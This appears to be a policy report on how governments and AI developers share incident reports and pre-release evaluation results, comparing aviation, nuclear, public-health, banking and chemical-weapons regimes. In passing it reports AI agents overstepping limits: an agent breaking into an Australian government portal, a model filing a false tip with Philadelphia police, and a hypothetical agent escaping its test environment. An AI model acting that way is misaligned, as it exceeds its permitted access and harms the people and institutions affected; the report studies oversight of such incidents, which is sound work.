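Anthropic's head of safeguards also gave evidence in Sydney, saying that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. A negative result like this helps a government narrow down where to look. Australia got it after a scandal, at a public hearing of its parliament. A smaller country might find it harder to get senior staff from two American companies to attend.

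Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, but Australia has not introduced it. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI-related cyber risks. Under these, officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but the recommendations create no duty to report and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). If an agent broke into another Australian portal now, reporting would depend more on the developer's promise than on any AI reporting rule.

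### How soon is "immediately"?

Singapore responded to the Australian case by asking for faster notice. On 13 October its coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened.

OpenAI agreed two days later but did not commit to a specific deadline. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. This is weaker than what Kwon had told the Australians the week before. The company could still take weeks to become confident before contacting the organisation, which is roughly how OpenAI explained the delay in August.

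Lehane also pointed out that governments want different things. Some prefer a deep analysis, he said, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He thought each government should set its own deadline, within a common set of standards. A developer can easily accommodate both preferences by sending a short warning at once and the analysis later. A government that does not want early warnings could say so in advance. No company can work out every government's preferences during an incident, so somebody would have to collect them beforehand.

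For cases found in its review, OpenAI lets the affected organisations decide whether it names them publicly. If they choose not to be named, it publishes a general account of what it found and did. This protects the victims and probably makes them more willing to cooperate. But another government that runs similar software may then see only the general account, which may not be enough for it to check its own systems. OpenAI's practice, as Lehane described it, does not include confidential technical warnings to countries the incident did not reach.

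Singapore also has an agreement with Anthropic, signed around the time the company opened an office there in October. It covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Local organisations can apply to use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own cybersecurity. But the agreement does not include priority access to unreleased models, so Singapore has no assured way to run its own tests before release.

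Borders explain only part of the delay in these cases. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Although the company and the police force were in the same country, the delay was only a few weeks shorter than Australia's.

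Companies also lack an agreed standard for what to report. OpenAI first publicly discussed what it called the "wiki incident" after Reuters ran a story about it. It then said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment, and that it was working on this with dozens of government agencies around the world (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). If each agency sets its own terms, developers will face dozens of standards.

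### What the Network shares

The Network is the closest thing to a standing multilateral arrangement for sharing test results. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the group's name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which fairly describes their joint testing so far.

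| Exercise | Led by | What the members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented content and use of several languages | Small differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm | Safeguards work better in some languages than in others, and so do AI systems that grade the answers |
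| Third exercise, 2025 | Singapore and the UK | Open and closed models acting as agents, on tasks about leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Mostly lessons about how to test agents |

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) is the members' account of the third exercise. They took their tasks from public benchmarks and, because agent testing was so new, focused on problems of method more than on how well the models performed.

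In these exercises, members mainly shared methods across borders. The exercises used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and public benchmarks, so they did not require members to reveal confidential results or developers to hand over unreleased models. Members may exchange more in private.

The work is still necessary, because a score is of little use to another country unless it knows the test conditions. But a government could take part in all three exercises without learning anything about dangerous capabilities in upcoming models. The US, whose companies build many of those models, helped to lead the first exercise but is not named as a participant in the second or third.

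Britain and the United States have shared test results on unreleased models. In late 2024 their AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published reports on both. This required a close security relationship between the two governments, the cooperation of both companies, and agreements made in advance.

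### Washington and the British institute

Governments can easily lose access to models before release. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

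Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their newest models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the administration wanted time to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, American testers must have had GPT-6 Astra before the British tested it.

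The American reasoning makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American systems, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. These are reasons for the United States to test first, but not to withhold the results from an ally. In practice, the two can have a similar effect. If the American review lasts until the day of release, the British institute loses its chance to test the model beforehand, even without a refusal.

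The dispute eased in October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit called this a reversal of the US policy. Narayan attributed the access to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

It's not clear how complete the reversal was. Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The reported request, however, had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. British ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so it's difficult to say exactly what it regained. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone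 else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain has a well-funded institute and long-standing agreements with the main developers, but it still had to negotiate with the US government. Other countries can presumably expect less. Earlier in the year, the US government had gone further by blocking Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

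### Agreements between governments

Governments have also started to make political arrangements, such as the US–China channel for AI incidents, which had an exchange due in November. A direct line between the two countries with the most advanced developers could be valuable in an emergency, for instance if each side suspected the other of an attack that an agent had carried out by mistake. But the channel includes only those two countries, so Australia has no place in it, even though an American model entered the Australian portal.

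France proposed a group within the G7, the club of large advanced economies, with talks due in December. The US declined to join. In September, Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" after Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles and standards. If the main objection is to global rules, it should matter less for a group that only exchanges information, since members wouldn't have to accept any. But without the US, the other six governments would have to get reports on most of the leading models directly from American companies.

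The Paris Call followed on 9 November, and press accounts differ on who signed it. This matters little for a statement of principle, but anyone sending confidential data to a group needs to know who belongs to it.

### Where each arrangement stops

For an incident report or test result to reach another country, someone has to detect the event or run the test, decide to share what they found, send it to an office that can use it, and allow that office to pass it on. Existing arrangements stop at different steps in this process.

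| Arrangement | Step at which it stops |
|---|---|
| Direct notice from a developer | The decision to share: the company judges when it is confident enough, and it may tell only the organisation affected |
| The Network's joint tests | The exchange of results: members compare methods, with no duty to share confidential findings |
| British testing agreements | Access to the model, if Washington objects; after that, passing the results to a third country |
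| US–China channel | Passing a warning on to anyone else |
| France's G7 proposal | Membership: the government of most leading developers declined |
| Paris Call | Turning a political statement into named senders, recipients and types of data |

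## How have other fields pooled sensitive safety data?

Governments have exchanged sensitive safety data about aircraft, reactors, epidemics, banks and chemical plants for years, sometimes decades. The people and companies that supplied the data feared blame, lost business or exposed secrets, much as AI developers do now, and each field found its own way to reassure them.

| Field | What members share | Who sees it | What protects the supplier |
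|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: accident investigations | Facts and causes of accidents | Countries with a stake in the accident, then the public | Investigators don't assign blame; limits on other uses of the records |
| Aviation: US crew reports | Mistakes and near misses | NASA; others see reports without names | Anonymity and limited protection from penalties |
| Nuclear: early notification | Radioactive releases that may cross a border | The IAEA and countries at risk | The sender can mark details as confidential |
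| Nuclear: operating experience | Unusual events at power plants | Participating countries | Restricted access |
| Public health | Outbreaks and other events that may spread | The World Health Organization (WHO), then other countries if they need to act | Limits on when the WHO can pass information on |
| Banking | Large banks' funding and exposures to one another | Named staff at bank supervisors | Restricted access; only totals go further |
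| Chemical weapons | Declarations about chemicals and plants; inspection findings | Inspectorate staff who need it; members see declarations | Classification by the supplier, secrecy agreements, penalties for staff |

### Aviation: investigation without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 of its founding treaty. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) gives the two main principles. An investigation exists only to prevent further accidents, so it doesn't apportion blame or liability. Investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere.

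The country where an aircraft accident happens normally leads the investigation. It notifies the other countries concerned, such as those of the airline and the manufacturer, and they can take part. A country that lost many citizens can appoint an expert who may visit the scene, see the factual information that the lead country releases and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Australia had no comparable right when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

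Annex 13 also separates early facts from later analysis. Investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months. If they need longer, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

Courts can still assign blame in separate proceedings, so witnesses need some assurance about how their statements will be used. Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings outside the investigation, unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the damage to future investigations. ICAO explains in workshop slides that investigators need this protection to get unrestricted access to evidence. ICAO adopted Annex 13 in 1951, but its Assembly was still asking for better protection of accident records in 2013, according to ICAO's manual on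 the subject.

Flying has become far safer since Annex 13 was adopted in 1951, though better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed. Compliance with the annex is uneven, and the airlines' trade association has complained for years that many final reports come out late or never. States also withhold evidence when political tensions are high enough. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Moscow secretly recovered the flight recorders, and ICAO did not get the tapes until the Soviet Union had collapsed.

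Most mistakes in aviation never lead to an accident. In the United States, crews and other staff can report them in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of a failure by competing airlines to share information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

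The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a system for reporting safety problems but handed it to NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA can't use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The reports have revealed hazards that were not known from any other source.

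The US rail regulator tried to copy this success, with NASA again receiving the reports. Only 23 of 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Besides a trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality, companies evidently needed to believe that they would get something useful back.

### Nuclear power: one channel for warnings, another for lessons

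The nuclear industry's warning system dates from the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but other countries found out only two days later, after radiation alarms went off at a Swedish power plant. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in September.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to notify others "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, if a radioactive release may physically affect them. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Details such as the cause and the likely spread follow as they become available. Each member and the IAEA name a contact point available at all hours. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

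The duty applies only if the release could affect radiological safety in another country, so some releases can go unreported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. European researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has acknowledged an accident. The concentrations outside Russia were too low to harm people's health, so the release may have fallen below the convention's threshold, but other governments still had to work out for themselves what had happened.

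Countries share lessons through a separate channel, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They send in accounts of unusual events at their nuclear power plants, including near misses. Only participating countries can read these accounts, a restriction meant to encourage frankness. Wei and Heim note that a country must generally have its own national reporting system before it can join. National authorities can then filter out events of purely local interest and pass on those that could be useful to other countries.

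The two agencies publish summaries of these lessons every few years. Outsiders can't read the underlying reports, so it's hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented.

The IAEA's founding statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. But this clause doesn't bind the governments that receive information from the agency, and an AI developer would probably worry about those governments at least as much as about the agency's staff.

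### Public health: a duty to notify

SARS began to spread in southern China in late 2002, but the Chinese government did not report it to the WHO until February 2003. It had no legal duty to do so, because the International Health Regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

The WHO's members adopted new Regulations in 2005, which combine a short list with a test. Countries must always notify the WHO of four diseases, even if there is only a single case:

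- smallpox
- polio caused by the wild virus
- SARS
- human influenza caused by a new subtype of the virus

For any other event, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that at least two of these criteria are met: the event's impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and there is a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

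The WHO can use a notification to verify and assess the event and to help the country respond. It generally can't share the details with all other members until it has a specific reason, such as confirmed spread across borders. It can also collect unofficial reports without waiting for a notification, and ask the country to verify them. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can tell other members what it knows.

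This power proved useful at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a formal notification. According to the WHO's timeline, it asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

In other cases, the government itself finds out late. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, but Guinea did not notify the WHO until March 2014, largely because local health workers had not recognised the disease. The 24-hour limit did not help, because the clock starts only once officials have assessed the event. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents have the same weakness if nobody is checking the logs for incidents.

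Prompt reporting can also hurt the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The WHO had advised against such bans but couldn't prevent them. Similarly, if a government told an AI body about a serious flaw in one of its companies' models, other members might soon ban the model, even if the body itself had no power to punish anyone.

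### Banking: confidential data on a few large firms

Banking is the closest match to AI in that its most sensitive data concern a few very large companies. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, supervisors in one country often couldn't tell how much banks in another stood to lose. Later that year, participating countries began collecting each bank's 20 largest exposures to other banks, to other financial institutions and to ordinary companies, and sharing the data in a limited way. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* describes how this project ran until March 2013, when a more detailed report on the top 50 exposures replaced it.

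The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks, hosts the International Data Hub. The hub collects confidential data from national supervisors on large banks' credit, funding and balance sheets. Its analysts can then see links between banks that no single supervisor could see.

The hub protects the banks mainly by limiting who can see which data. Confidential reports go to designated staff at supervisory authorities in the banks' home countries, according to the BIS. Selected international financial institutions sometimes receive special reports, but these contain only aggregate figures, and all the supervisors must approve them first. No one else may receive the data. According to the FSB (2013), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, a multilateral framework governs the sharing, and the participating authorities oversee it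 through their own governance group.

By 2023, the hub was receiving data on 25 of the world's systemically important banks, more than 80% of the total, and on five that mattered mainly to their own countries. The supervisors came from 11 jurisdictions, according to a speech from the US bank regulator OCC (2023). The authorities publish little about what the hub has achieved, so its survival and growth are the best available evidence that it works. Supervisors presumably would not have kept supplying such sensitive data for ten years if they had found the results useless or the security poor.

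Two features made this easier than it would be for AI. First, bank supervisors already had the legal power to demand the data from their own banks, while most governments have no such power over AI developers. Second, only jurisdictions that report data to the hub receive data on one named bank's dealings with another, according to slides published by CEMLA (2017), an association of Latin American central banks. Under the same rule, an AI hub would give detailed reports to the United States, China and perhaps a few others. Countries such as Australia would get only totals, even for incidents that affected them.

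### Chemical weapons: sharing secrets among rivals

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires rival states to give each other information about their chemical industries. They declare what certain plants make, use and trade, and international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check a selection of the sites. At the end of 2024 the convention had 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, and 80 of them had declared a total of 5,502 industrial facilities, according to OPCW (2025). The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024.

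Chemical companies have trade secrets to protect, so the treaty contains detailed rules on confidentiality. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the organisation request only the minimum information it needs and bars inspectors from recording unrelated things they happen to see. Some especially sensitive documents can stay locked up at the plant.

The supplying state decides whether its information is confidential, and the OPCW's director-general can also classify information if its release could do damage. The three classification levels are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Under guidance from OPCW (2008), officials choose a level by considering how much harm disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and how much advantage it could give someone else.

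OPCW staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. The rules also bind member states, which avoids the gap in the IAEA's statute. Members receive the declarations they need to check each other's compliance. They must protect these declarations at the assigned confidentiality level and, if asked, explain how they handle them.

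The annex offers less help to a company whose secrets leak. The director-general must investigate, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity from prosecution. But the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company may be able to claim compensation only from an individual.

The OPCW set out its full confidentiality policy in May 1997, within weeks of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect (OPCW, 1997). Members therefore knew how it would treat their information before it had collected much.

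By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that eight states had declared under the convention, including more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous category. Undeclared weapons are harder to verify, and the OPCW has spent more than a decade trying to establish the full extent of Syria's programme.

The OPCW's record on confidentiality is more mixed. In 2024, members made ten errors in handling confidential information, down from 25 the year before, after the OPCW gave them extra training. Staff faced many cyberattacks, some sophisticated and aimed at particular people. An intruder got into the headquarters in December 2021, and the remaining security improvements will cost €6 million. Some threats come from members. In 2018 the Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless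 network from a nearby car park.

The best-documented breach came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 an internal assessment of an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian city of Douma appeared on a website. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the former inspector who wrote the assessment had given outside professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. It also found that a second former inspector had discussed confidential details with staff who had no need to know them. Investigators interviewed 29 people but could not establish who had sent the assessment to the website.

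This account comes from the organisation itself, whose findings the two men had publicly questioned, and neither man cooperated with the inquiry. The case did not involve a company's trade secrets, but it shows that secrecy agreements and classification levels can fail to stop an insider who believes the public ought to know something. Some people at an AI body would probably feel the same about an alarming test result.

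### Patterns across nine industries

In November 2025, Wei and Heim compared incident reporting across nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They drew seven design features from the research literature, such as a system's goal, who sends and receives the reports, and what happens afterwards. They then classified 28 reporting channels in seven of the industries, leaving out workplace safety and healthcare because they were too decentralised.

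The comparison identifies common designs and gives plausible reasons for them, but it can't show how much safety each feature adds. The team also chose industries with well-established reporting, so the comparison probably underrepresents failures like the rail scheme.

Near misses make up most of the available evidence on safety. In one hospital study that the comparison cites, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Most industries collect reports of near misses and harmful events through the same system. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and safety researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. This evidence supports GovAI's view that authorities should hear about AI near misses, but gives less support to making such reports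 compulsory.

Anonymity is mainly useful for individuals, because employees fear reprisals, though some don't trust even anonymous systems. Companies that must report by law usually do so under their own names, though often in confidence. Investigators can't ask follow-up questions when a report is anonymous. Legal protection may be as important as hiding names. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

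Who receives the reports depends on their purpose. Regulators usually handle compulsory reports from companies, because they can investigate and impose penalties. Agencies without such powers, like NASA, usually run systems meant for learning from incidents. People who report incidents trust these agencies more, and the agencies have less reason to avoid bad news, whereas a regulator may worry that many reports will make it look incompetent. Few systems manage both enforcement and learning, so Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems.

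Compulsory reporting can still be worthwhile. The comparison cites research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, but companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Closing this loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by a further 13%.

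Having too many separate reporting systems can also cause problems. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap. AI reporting is at an earlier stage, but California and New York already have different deadlines for largely the same incidents.

### What carries over to AI

An AI body could adopt the nuclear convention's round-the-clock contact points and short first notices with few changes. It could also follow the health Regulations, which combine a short list of events that countries must always report with a few questions for deciding whether to report others. Reporting could then start before anyone has agreed on a full definition of an AI incident.

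The crew reporting system is harder to copy for AI. A report from one of many thousands of pilots reveals little about its author once NASA has removed the names. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a description of what a model did may be enough to identify its developer. The OPCW has a similar problem concealing the identity of one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons. Its official documents call the country "a State Party" at the country's request, but arms control researchers widely identify it as South Korea.

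Wei and Heim give other reasons to doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing, and they have almost no trade unions, which help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. Harm from AI also occurs in many industries. The banking hub and the OPCW are better models here because they control who works with the data and what those people may do with it, and don't try to hide from them who supplied it.

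A second difficulty is that AI safety data can be dangerous to share. ICAO can publish accident reports because they rarely help anyone cause another crash, but a working jailbreak, or a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, could help an attacker. The chemical weapons rules are again the most relevant precedent, since they let an organisation collect less and leave the most sensitive documents with their owner. Even so, hackers have targeted the OPCW, and a central store of unreleased models' weaknesses would be at least as attractive a target, including to the organisation's own members.

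The leading developers are also concentrated in two rival states, the United States and China. The Cold War precedents give fair reason to expect that rivals will join such arrangements, but less reason to expect that they will be candid. Washington and Moscow both joined the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but Moscow hid the flight recorders and, decades later, denied any link to the ruthenium cloud.

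The two governments are also more likely to exchange urgent warnings than evaluation results, because evaluation results can reveal more to a rival. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a better reactor from a warning about a radioactive cloud. But a report that an AI agent broke out of its test environment by an unexpected route may reveal how capable an unreleased model is.

Finally, there is still no agreed definition of an AI incident, but the other fields arguably had to cope with rivalry and poor definitions too. The health Regulations once covered only three diseases. Bank supervisors began with a list of 20 exposures. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, more than two decades after its founding. OPCW members did not wait for clean data before sharing it, and chemical weapons inspectors still have to work with inconsistent records. When OPCW staff compared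 the records of 807 chemical shipments between members, all large enough to declare, they found discrepancies in 567, about 70%.

This argument is convincing on definitions but weaker on rivalry, because most of these arrangements followed a disaster that had made the harm of withholding information obvious. Chernobyl led to a treaty within five months, and Lehman's collapse led to data sharing by the end of the year. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far done much less damage, so governments may feel less pressure to share. Time is also a problem, because aviation's protections developed over more than 60 years, while a new AI model can make last year's test results obsolete.

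## Why do companies and governments hold data back, and what guarantees would change that?

Without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to push them, AI developers and governments will share sensitive data only if they expect sharing it to do them little harm. Many already see the benefit of sharing. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among priorities for AI security, and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

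The table pairs each of the main concerns with the guarantee that best answers it.

| Whose concern | Concern | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Competitors learn trade secrets | Purpose limitation; originator control | Recipients can't forget what they have read |
| Companies | Plaintiffs use reports in court | Safe harbour in liability law | Each country needs its own law |
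| Companies | Sharing with rivals breaks competition law | Safe harbour in competition law | Private plaintiffs may still sue |
| Companies | Bad publicity | Exemption from public-records requests | Readers can often guess the developer |
| Companies | Fines follow disclosure | Separation from enforcement | Some members are also regulators |
| Governments | Secrets leak to rivals | Fewer recipients; staff secrecy with penalties | Staff rules don't bind member governments |
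| Governments | Rivals catch up technically | Originator control | The supplier can block a useful warning |
| Governments | Attackers exploit unpatched weaknesses | Delay in sharing details until a fix exists | Other users stay exposed in the meantime |
| Governments | Companies stop cooperating | Company consent before data go abroad | The company can refuse |

### Trade secrets and reputation

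An account of how a model failed often reveals how it works. It may describe an agent's tools and instructions and the safeguards that missed the problem, all of which would interest a competitor. Removing these secrets while keeping the report useful is hard. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an account of negotiations between developers and outside evaluators in autumn 2026, cites a person familiar with such dealings who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

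Purpose limitation, which restricts what recipients may do with shared information, works best for narrow technical facts. A company that learns which internet addresses an attacker used can block them, but can't do much else with the list. The use of general findings is harder to restrict. An engineer who reads that a rival's model became much better at hacking after a certain kind of training will remember it, and if the engineer's own company later tries the same training, it would be hard to prove that the report was the reason.

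*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), which considers what the two institutes should share with other members of the Network, warns that leaked evaluation results could point competitors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. It adds that safety research also makes AI systems more reliable, so it is often hard to separate from product development, and a rule limiting shared information to safety purposes would then be hard to apply.

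Under originator control, a developer could let its own government and two others read a report, and none of the three could show it to a fourth without the developer's permission. This is more reassuring than a general promise of confidentiality, but it gives the developer a veto, which it could use to keep the details of an embarrassing flaw from a country that the flaw has already harmed. An international body would therefore need an exception for urgent danger, and developers would want to know in advance exactly when it applied.

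Companies also worry about publicity, perhaps more now that the leading developers may soon sell shares to the public at very high valuations. Exempting incident reports from public-records requests would reduce that risk. California already exempts the reports it receives, but when several governments hold a report, any one without a similar exemption could have to release it. Other companies have probably noticed that the Australian government released its messages about the OpenAI breach. An international body could require members to exempt shared reports from their records laws before they receive any. Some democracies would find that hard to accept, and it would not stop the victims of an incident from talking. Removing the developer's name from a report would also give little protection, because there are so few developers.

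### Lawsuits

Companies already hesitate to record AI failures because the records could be used against them in court. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and a frank account of what went wrong could help the plaintiff. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same functions without being labelled "incidents". McGregor argues that the legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits awaiting the result.

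McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This may well make products safer, but the knowledge stays inside the company. If the protection comes from the confidentiality of legal advice, the company can lose it by showing the material to outsiders. An international body would need the stronger protection of a safe harbour in liability law.

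A safe harbour can protect a company's incident report without excusing the conduct it describes. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies does this. Companies must report these incidents to the government, but plaintiffs can't use the report, or drafts written solely for it, as evidence. They can still sue over the harm and obtain the company's ordinary records. Victims are therefore no worse off than if the report had never been written, and the company has less reason to avoid writing it.

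Receiving information can create liability too. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A warning from an international body would have the same effect. If the body told five developers that their agents shared a flaw, each would have a documented warning, and some might prefer not to receive one. But a law that protected companies that ignored warnings would defeat the purpose of sending them. It's better to make the warnings standard and compulsory to receive, so that no company can gain by opting out.

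Courts apply their own country's law, so an American safe harbour would not stop a suit in Germany or Brazil. But Congress could remove more of the risk than any other legislature, because most leading Western developers are American and American discovery is unusually broad.

McGregor suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, because they have collected data on software vulnerabilities for decades and the politics are easier. This would be a sensible start for an international body too, but it would leave out failures that aren't about security, such as the false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police.

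### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on matters such as prices or output, and a conversation about safety can drift into those subjects. Developers disagree on how much this should worry them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Within days OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

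American enforcers mostly agree with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the biggest firms from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. That statement covers technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans.

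By this reasoning, most of what an international body would handle, including jailbreaks and incident reports, is fairly safe to share. Evaluation results on unreleased models are riskier because they can reveal what a competitor is about to sell and roughly when. The body could largely avoid this problem by sending those results only to governments. A company that reports to a government isn't making an agreement with its rivals, but that could change if the body then passed the report on to them.

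Official guidance can come too late for an urgent warning because, as Just Security points out, the agencies' procedures for reviewing a particular plan often take months. It also binds only the agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue. On 18 September four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The case is about the pace of development, not incident reports, but a company lawyer might conclude from it that even asking for permission is dangerous.

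Only a statute can limit private suits directly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that exchange cyber threat information from liability under competition law. But the act is temporary and may lapse, so companies can't rely much on its protection. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that political objections were among the things delaying a long-term renewal.

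A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would add protection specifically for AI. Companies could share information about risks such as the theft or weaponisation of American models by adversaries, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal. The department would exclude companies' submissions from public-records releases.

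PolicyRisk (2026) explains that the protection would be an affirmative defence. A company would still have to go to court and show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security. That burden deters abuse, but it may not reassure a cautious lawyer much.

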